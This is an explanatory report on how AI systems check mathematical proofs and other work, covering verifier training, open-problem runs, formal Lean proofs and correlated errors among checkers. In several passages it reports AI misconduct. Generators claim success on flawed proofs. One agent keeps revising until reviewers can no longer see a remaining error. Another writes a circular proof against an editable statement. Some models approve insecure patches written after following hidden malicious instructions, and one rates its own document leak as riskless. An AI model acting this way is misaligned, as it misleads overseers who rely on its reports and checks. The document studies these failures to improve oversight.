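DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both writes and checks proofs. Its developers trained the checker, which they call the verifier, first. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier lists the flaws in a proof and then gives its own score. In training, its reward was

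1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

This reward gives a verifier full marks for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. An invented flaw does harm later, when a model uses the criticism to try to repair the proof.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier lost reward for inventing a flaw even when its score was right. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The rise may overstate how much the analyses improved, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier used to train the verifier.

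Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, because the report shows the meta-verifier where to look. OSVerify, a later proof checker described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), also uses one agent to propose errors and another to validate them. Like the second stage of auto mode, this second check can remove false alarms but cannot find errors the first agent missed.

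The developers then trained the generator, the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They made honest assessment part of its reward:

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment

The accuracy term uses the same formula as the verifier's reward. The table shows the result when the assessment gets full marks for quality.

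| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting failure earns the generator more reward than bluffing, and a correct proof earns the most. But the generator still does best by claiming success whenever a proof is more likely right than wrong, which is too low a standard for a gate. If it believes a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being worthless, claiming success earns 60% of the self-assessment reward on average, and admitting failure earns 40%.

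For the hardest problems, the system therefore checks each proof 64 times. It starts with 64 proofs of the same statement, then revises the best-scoring ones in response to the criticisms and checks the new versions. This continues for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 checks. By this stage, a single model both writes and checks the proofs.

If each check has a 90% chance of missing a certain flaw and the checks err independently, the chance that all 64 miss it is only about 0.1%. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject many sound proofs. With a false rejection rate of 1% per check, 53% of sound proofs would pass all 64, and with a rate of 5%, only 4% would. The system can use such a strict rule only because its verifier rarely rejects sound proofs. Repeating the check doesn't help if every check misses the flaw for the same reason, for example because the model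 treats a false theorem as true.

In the last two training rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring with an automatic procedure that labelled a proof correct if repeated checks found no confirmed flaw. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but a proof whose flaw every check missed would have become a training example of a correct proof.

Mathematicians graded the final contest proofs from DeepSeek's system. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It also scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 DeepSeek problems, but this evidence is weaker because DeepSeek's verifier did the grading, and the generator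 had been trained to produce proofs that this verifier scores highly.

Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and that on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. A gate should behave this way, but the model failed to fully solve only four problems across the three contests, which is too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would get through.

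### Aletheia on 700 open problems

Open problems are a harder test because nobody has a solution to compare with. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, which Google DeepMind built for such problems. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser repairs them. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the generator starts again if the solution is critically flawed. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out.

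All three agents use the same base model, a version of Gemini Deep Think. Feng and colleagues separated them because the model missed flaws while writing a solution but could recognise them when given suitable instructions and the finished solution without the reasoning behind it. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws because training encourages it to bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong solution seem better supported than it is. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier for a similar reason.

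The verifier also lets Aletheia report failure instead of returning a solution. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues found the reports of failure useful when working with the system, since an expert can take a long time to refute a plausible but wrong proof.

In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on 700 problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open. Human experts then graded the solutions that its verifier had passed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, and their February paper gives the breakdown:

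| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| No solution passed the verifier | 488 |
| Passed, but too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Passed, but fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Passed and valid, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Passed, valid and answering the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 solutions that the experts could grade, 68.5% were flawed and only 6.5% did what the problem asked. The contrast with the exercises is partly due to the Erdős run's substantially weaker base model. The problems were also much harder, so a larger share of the solutions that reached the verifier were wrong.

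If Aletheia produced no correct solution to any of the 488 problems without an accepted one, it failed to produce a valid argument on 625 problems and accepted a flawed one on 137 of them, a false acceptance rate of roughly 22%. The rate for a single check may be much lower, because the verifier could check several attempts at the same problem.

These error rates were too high for the verifier to serve as the final gate, but it reduced the number of problems that needed human attention from 700 to 212. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists, narrowed these down further before the experts closely read the remaining ones.

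Feng and colleagues count five of the 13 successes as new solutions in one paper and four in the other, and the rest already existed in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. Deep Think alone, with about twice the computation, solved eight of the 13. This comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had already solved.

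Some flaws are hard to detect from the proof alone. In one solution, Aletheia's model attributed a "classical result" to a real paper by János Galambos that does not contain it. Training the model to search the web had greatly reduced references to invented papers, but the model still misquoted real ones. A checker has to look up the cited paper to catch such errors.

Access to the literature can also mislead a checker. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step proof-checking agent on two proofs by Aletheia, one sound and one flawed. In the sound proof, the agent at first marked a correct step as flawed because it differed from what the agent had found in the literature. The agent rejected the flawed proof in nine of ten runs. In the other run, it marked the faulty step as valid at the outset without examining it carefully.

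### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The 50 valid solutions to unintended questions are a different kind of false acceptance. Suppose a problem asks for whole numbers that satisfy

*x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³

The answer 0, 1 and 1 is arithmetically correct, but anyone who knows the subject would understand that the question is about positive numbers, for which no solution exists.

Feng and colleagues found that when a question's wording is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would find it obviously unintended. A verifier that receives only the same wording can easily accept the same reading, so it may check every step correctly and still approve a useless proof.

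Checking a proof's argument and checking that it answers the right question are separate jobs. DeepSeek's scoring rules give 0 to a solution that does not address the problem. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives its proof checker a separate category for misreading the problem, which the checker can apply to the whole solution rather than to a particular line.

These instructions tell a checker to look for a misreading, but the checker may need Erdős's original paper or someone who knows the field to determine what he meant. A very short solution to an old problem is a warning sign, though an unreliable one. Most of the listed problems that Aletheia actually solved were also quite elementary, and had apparently stayed open because few people had looked at them.

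### Reviewers who must all approve

Google DeepMind's system, described in *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), involves a mathematician while the work is still going on. A coordinating agent agrees the research question with the mathematician and divides the project among other agents. Each part ends in a written report. Several reviewer agents check the report's logic, references and computer results, and the part counts as complete only when all of them approve. If the agent responsible cannot satisfy the reviewers, it can escalate. The system then marks the work as unfinished and warns the user that the report may contain unresolved problems.

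Zheng and colleagues describe two ways this review fails. One, which they call "reviewer-pleasing bias", occurs when an agent cannot repair a flawed argument but must still satisfy the reviewers. It keeps revising until they can no longer detect the error, which is still there. Humans can also find such arguments hard to untangle. The bias is relatively rare, but approval after many rounds may be weaker evidence that an argument is correct than approval at the first reading, because the revisions may have hidden an error without fixing it.

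The other failure is endless disagreement. The agent keeps revising, the reviewers keep rejecting, and the reasoning often becomes increasingly detached from reality. Zheng and colleagues call this a "death spiral". Escalation is meant to stop these loops, but they still occur. Early users learned to recognise them and to trust the output less when they happened.

A rejected proof can still be useful to a mathematician. Marc Lackenby asked the system whether every finite group has a description, by generators and relations, from which no relation can be removed without making the group infinite. One of the reviewers suggested a way to prove that it does. The agent wrote up a proof, and a reviewer found a gap in it. Lackenby could still read the rejected proof because the gate had not discarded it. He thought its strategy very clever and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. With his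 correction, the system completed the proof and settled an open problem.

In May 2026, the AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, compared with 19% for the model it is built on. The system had no limit on computation, so its reviewers may account for only part of the gain. The test was marked on final answers alone, so it does not measure how often the reviewers approve a flawed proof.

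### What a formal proof guarantees

Errors in review matter more when a system builds on accepted claims. Danus and Ansatz, two research systems discussed in *Turing Agent* (2026), have a language model review intermediate results before storing them for later use.

In formal proof, the author writes both the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions used, barring a bug in the kernel. The kernel is a sound verifier, like the plan validator for Blocksworld, so an agent cannot get a flawed proof accepted by rewording it until the error is hard to see.

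Getting a proof into this form is the difficult part. Zheng and colleagues note that formal provers could help only where existing libraries of formal mathematics cover the subject. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results, and its model wrote a Lean proof for each, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so formal checking did not gate the October release.

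The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two. The kernel would have rejected a formal version of that argument. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says an internal audit found it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs that have no formal version.

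Even when every result has a Lean proof, the kernel does not test whether the results are new, important or understandable to a reader. After the August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, calls a statement that doesn't match the intended meaning a misformalization. This can happen because the translation is wrong, the original leaves out a detail, or the original does not say what its author meant.

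Small slips in formalizing a problem can change it completely. *h1* (2026) reports several, including one in an Erdős problem about the smallest triangle whose corners belong to a set of points. The formal version allowed the same point to serve as more than one corner, which gives a triangle with no area. It also used a formula that can make areas negative. The kernel would accept a valid proof about these degenerate triangles, but that proof would not answer Erdős's question.

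An agent can also exploit a statement it is allowed to edit. Suppose the task is to find the largest number with some property, and the file has a placeholder called "answer". The agent could define "answer" as "the largest number with this property" and prove that the two are equal. The proof is valid but circular. *h1* does not count such results as solutions, and fixes the answer in advance where it can.

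Aletheia's results show how much the accuracy of the formal statement could matter. If all 200 graded solutions had been translated into Lean along with the model's own reading of each problem, the kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments but could have accepted all 63 valid ones, 50 of which (79%) answered the wrong question. If experts had written the formal statements correctly, the kernel would have rejected those 50 as well.

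Formal checking leaves people with less to check, but someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Sometimes even the original problem is unclear. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for the problem when its wording on the problem website was vague and Erdős's intention was uncertain. Lean's kernel could confirm that the proof was valid, but not that the formal statement matched what Erdős meant.

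The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* periodically run AI systems on the collection to find bad statements through proof attempts. Each run may solve a problem or reveal that its statement needs revision. Formalising a problem can also improve the original statement. Several attempts to write Erdős Problem 978 in Lean led to a more precise version in ordinary language.

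## Why separately built checkers fail on the same cases

Most work has no proof kernel to check it, so designers often add a second model and assume that it won't repeat the first one's mistakes. Software engineers made the same assumption about people in the late 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming. Several programmers write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the majority answer is used. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only one in a million. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs so cheap to write.

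### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

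The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs would have worked very poorly as worker and checker. One California program failed 97 times. A Virginia program that was right on 99.77% of all inputs failed on 94 of those 97, so it would have been wrong in almost every case where the first program needed checking. Another California program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine Virginia programs. The programs' overall accuracy did not show which pairs would fail together.

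Some joint failures happened because programmers made the same mistake. The specification required each program to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which it can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it doesn't. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Their programs failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

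However, programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is unreliable when precision is limited, but this fault caused joint failures on only eight inputs. Programs could also fail together because of different mistakes. Many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but the same kind of input exposed them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later explained this in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990).

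### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a later UCLA study in which identical faults were rare.

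Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. The later UCLA study counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which gave the programmers little freedom to write different programs.

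The best support for Knight and Leveson's result came from a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs written at four universities, and one of the critics helped run it. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that the failures were not independent.

Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed, because a control system that cannot settle on an answer has failed too. Criticism of this choice is stronger for a gate than for a missile system, because a gate that compares two outputs can stop and escalate when they disagree. Such a gate would have caught some of these errors, so the 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on the inputs where two programs could have agreed on a wrong output.

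Redundancy still reduced failures in the experiment. A single program failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million. The programs were small and solved one problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would generalize. But a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), also concludes that separately developed versions improve reliability by an uncertain amount and that they cannot be assumed to fail independently.

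### How hard cases produce joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. Their explanation assumes only that some inputs are harder than others.

The same reasoning applies to a working agent and its checker. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the working agent errs on case *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses an error on that case. Suppose that on any one case the two events are independent, so the chance of both is *a*(*x*)·*b*(*x*). The overall chance of an undetected error is the average of this product over all cases:

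average of *a*·*b* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The last term is the covariance, the average of (*a*(*x*) − average of *a*) × (*b*(*x*) − average of *b*). It is positive if cases that are harder than average for the working agent also tend to be harder than average for the checker. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs written by programmers from the same population, so *a* and *b* are the same function. The covariance is then the variance of *a*, which is zero only if every case is equally hard.

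Suppose that 90% of cases are routine, with a failure rate of 1% for both agents, and that 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 41%. Each agent's average failure rate is 5%, so independence implies a joint failure rate of 0.25%. The actual rate is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%

The checker therefore accepts about 34% of the working agent's errors (1.69 divided by 5), because 82% of those errors occur in the hard cases, where the checker is also weak. A test with planted errors spread evenly over all cases would show a miss rate of only 5%.

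In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extend the model to versions developed by different methods, for which different cases may be hard. They show that using different methods reduces the chance of joint failure. The table keeps the working agent from the example and varies only which cases are hard for the checker. The checker's average failure rate is 5% in every row.

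| Cases the checker finds hard | Both fail | Share of the working agent's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10% | 1.69% | 33.8% |
| None, because all are equally hard | 0.25% | 5.0% |
| A different 10% | 0.09% | 1.8% |

The last checker does better than an independent one because it is most accurate on the cases where the working agent makes the most mistakes. All three checkers have the same average accuracy, so a developer comparing them on that measure alone would have no reason to prefer one.

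Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less than it seems it should. If a second checker with the same hard cases must also accept the work, undetected errors fall from 1.69% to 0.69% of cases. If the two checkers failed independently, the rate would be about 0.01%. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a designer who assumed independence would expect five versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but would need 17.

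Majority voting can increase errors. On a case that 60% of programmers would get wrong, a majority vote among three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 21 is wrong about 83% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation figure could describe joint failure, because its probability varies with the input. The same doubt applies to Anchan and Sen's *ρ*, the probability that a checker and the working agent share the cause of a failure. A value measured on routine cases is a poor guide to hard ones. For the rarest failures, measurement may be impossible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

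### Hundreds of models with similar errors

The model predicts joint failures for any two agents that find the same cases hard. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar errors are across more than 350 language models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

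Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To exclude this agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and calculated how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with a third for random choices among each question's three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

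Shared origins partly explain why models make the same errors. On the Hugging Face questions, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. But two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, still gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both missed. On Helm, the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones.

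Two models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These figures describe which wrong answers models choose, but a gate also depends on how often the models are wrong together. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts the working agent's answer if the two match. If the checker is wrong on half of the questions the working agent gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the checker accepts 30% of the agent's wrong answers.

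Kim, Garg and colleagues tested judges that graded other models' answers against their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, because they marked shared errors as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer. A weak checker can therefore reject a stronger agent's sound work in the cases where that agent is most useful.

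The résumé ratings suggest that false rejections overlap too. In one simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with 0.3% if every employer had picked applicants at random. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that sending wrongly rejected work to one model after another will eventually get it accepted.

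*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure of similarity. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues, the measure adjusts for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so it distinguishes two models that are certain of an answer from two that barely prefer it.

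Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This trend works against the common hope that better models will make better checkers for one another. A more capable checker misses fewer errors overall, but the errors it misses are increasingly the ones the working agent makes.

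### Rubric judges that were wrong in the same places

Most checking agents do work very different from answering multiple-choice questions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on tasks closer to that work and compared their verdicts with human ones. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and conversations against written criteria. Each judge had 5,003 verdicts to give, across nine panels drawn from seven public benchmarks. In two panels the judges decided whether an answer met each criterion, and in the other seven they mostly gave a rating on a scale.

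Three of the judges were the cheaper language models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The language models reason before they answer, so one might expect them to make mistakes on different cases from the decision models.

On all seven rating panels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The three language models also repeated most of Jev's most confident errors. On the items behind Jev's 12 most confident errors from each panel, they gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%).

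Two judges that are both too harsh would often agree on a wrong score even if they had nothing else in common. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. That baseline was 50.3%, so harshness explains much of the agreement but far from all of it. For the Decider, the agreement was 86.5% and the baseline was 47.9%.

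This overlap undermines a common form of escalation, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a second model. The combination can beat the second model only on cases that the cheap judge keeps and gets right but the second model would have got wrong. With Jev as the cheap judge, there were at most 14 such cases on any rating panel. In the main test, the best combination was 2.0 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, but the researchers had chosen the threshold for doubt on the same data they used to score it. When they chose the threshold on separate data, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and on six of the nine panels the combination did worse than the best single judge.

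When the second judge was a stronger, more expensive model from one of the same three companies, the gain over the best single judge at either price level was still at most 1.7 points. Letting several judges vote was no better.

Escalating only the cases where the first judge has low confidence fails to catch shared errors for two reasons. The cheap first judge has high confidence in many of its errors, so it never escalates them. Jev's most confident errors were also the ones that the other judges were most likely to repeat, so escalating them would seldom have helped. Escalation did save money, since a combination with either decision model first could usually match the best language model for less than half the cost.

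The Decider's results on learners' essays show that two judges can be wrong on the same items without giving the same answer. The language models were wrong in all 36 verdicts on its most confident errors there, but in 20 of them they gave an even lower score than the Decider. Across the whole panel, Gemini was right on 52.8% of the items the Decider got right and only 9.4% of those it got wrong. A measure based only on identical wrong answers would not capture this overlap.

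### Where shared errors come from

Two agents can fail on the same case because it is inherently hard, even if nothing connects them. The programmers who forgot one of the ways that three points can lie on a line worked separately, and some lived 3,000 miles apart. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the experiment wrote a program with several of the common faults. People and models can also find the same cases hard. Anthropic's human testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that auto mode had missed than of dangerous commands in general.

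Models trained on the same data can share errors that have nothing to do with how hard a case is. If two models learned the same false statement, both may accept it in an otherwise easy case. This can happen even when the models have different brand names. For example, the Decider's developers used a model from the GPT-5.6 family to label some of its training examples, and Luna, one of the judges in the comparison, belongs to that family. Most developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how much of the overlap in errors comes from shared data.

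A third source of shared failures is that checkers misread the standard in the same way. In the rubric study, Jev and all three language models scored work lower on average than the human raters did on six of the seven rating panels. Human raters placed 36% of their essay scores in the top two levels, while no language model placed more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, a different model would make the same mistake, but a better-written standard or a few scored examples might fix it. They did not test this, and the Decider's scores were much closer to the raters', so judges using the written criteria are not always so harsh.

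Keeping two agents apart can make this third problem worse. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for the 777 airliner because they would have required limits on communication between software and system engineers. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Two isolated teams may avoid copying each other's coding mistakes and still both build the wrong thing.

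Wrong labels only create the appearance of shared error, because two models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake. This affects accurate models most. Suppose a test has 20 wrongly marked questions. A model with 400 real errors would appear to make about 420, so roughly 5% of its apparent errors would be false. For a model with 20 real errors, the share would be about half. Wrong labels could therefore account for part of the rise in agreement between models as their accuracy increases.

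The rubric study suggests that bad labels account for some of the shared errors. On panels with several raters per item, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Nearly half of the essay labels were averages that fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. Against those labels, the Decider scored the essays almost half a level too low on average, but if the researchers had rounded down, its average would have matched the raters' almost exactly. Bad labels don't explain all the shared errors, since the judges also repeated some on items where all the raters agreed.

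### Whether open-ended review overlaps less

All the multiple-choice figures are open to the objection that the test format forces wrong answers to coincide. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, but a model reviewing a program or an argument can be wrong in many more ways.

Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Suppose one attracts 70% of all mistakes and the other two attract 15% each. Two unrelated models would then choose the same wrong answer in 53.5% of the cases where both err, compared with a third if the options were equally tempting. Much of Helm's 60% may therefore come from how examiners write questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and that more accurate models may prefer them, which could also explain part of the trend with accuracy.

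When two models choose the same wrong answer, the error gets through whether the cause was their training or a misleading question. However, real work may contain fewer misleading questions, or different ones.

The résumé ratings are not multiple choice, and the models' deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated there too, at about 0.65 for two average models from different companies. But every deviation is calculated from the same human rating, so any quirk in that rating appears in all the models' deviations and can inflate the correlation. If the human ratings varied at random as much as each model's did, two models with unrelated errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

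The rubric study is better evidence because the work was open-ended and the baseline accounted for a shared tendency to score too low. But each verdict was still a choice from a short scale. The 1986 experiment didn't have this limit because students wrote whole programs of several hundred lines. Those programs still failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

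Errors also coincide more easily in open-ended review. A checker that compares its own answer with the working agent's flags a disagreement even when both are wrong, as long as their mistakes differ. A reviewer who reads a finished program passes a bug by not mentioning it, and two reviewers can overlook the same bug for different reasons. The share of identical wrong answers on a multiple-choice test could therefore overstate or understate how often two reviewers miss the same bug. A direct measurement would take defects found after real reviews and count how many each reviewer had missed and how many both had, but none of these studies did this.

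## Whether a fresh session or a different model catches more

Designers can try to prevent shared errors by making the checker less dependent on the working agent. Several methods do this, and each removes a different cause.

| Change | What it could remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Review in a fresh session | Leniency towards work the model has just produced | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
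| Withhold the working agent's reasoning | The influence of a persuasive but faulty argument | Mistakes the model would make without hearing the argument |
| Give the checker a different role | Failure to look for a certain kind of problem | Problems the model cannot recognise |
| Use a different model | False beliefs and blind spots from one model's training | Cases that are hard for every model |
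| Give the checker different evidence | Reliance on a false or incomplete source | Poor judgement of good evidence |

A fresh session, a different model or different evidence won't fix a standard that leaves out what the user wanted. Changing the evidence can make a very large difference, as it did when Wu and colleagues gave an approver a report of each command's effects. The benefit of a fresh session or a different model is harder to measure.

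### What a fresh session removes

Asking an agent to check its own work in the same conversation takes the least computation, because the system can reuse most of what it has already computed. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. They had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The models gave the rating in the same response as the patch, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The researchers used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked.

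When GPT-5 rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time (an AUROC of 0.99). This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same response. GPT-5's ratings rose most for the broken patches, so the bias mainly increases false acceptances.

The researchers also collected insecure patches that models had written after following malicious instructions hidden in code comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if it reviewed the patch in the same conversation where it had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Letting a model reason for longer did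 not consistently help.

The bias was much weaker when the patch came from another model. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it separated good from bad 99% of the time, even when the conversation presented them as its own. A developer who tests a self-check on a fixed collection of other people's code could therefore conclude that it works as well as a fresh session, and notice the difference only once the check is in use.

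The conversations in these tests were short, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown. A fresh session also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, which may be why the models Tsui tested missed most of their natural errors even when the errors appeared to be someone else's.

### Ten kinds of review compared

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared fresh sessions and different models as reviewers of the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Song tested ten kinds of review on these 150 errors, running each kind three times on every piece, for 900 sessions in total. The reviewers other than Claude were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini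 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of findings that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a document has five planted errors and a review reports six problems, two of which match planted errors, the review's precision is 33%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 36%. A review has a high F1 only if its precision and recall are both reasonably high. The table gives averages over sessions.

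| Reviewer | What it received | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
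| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
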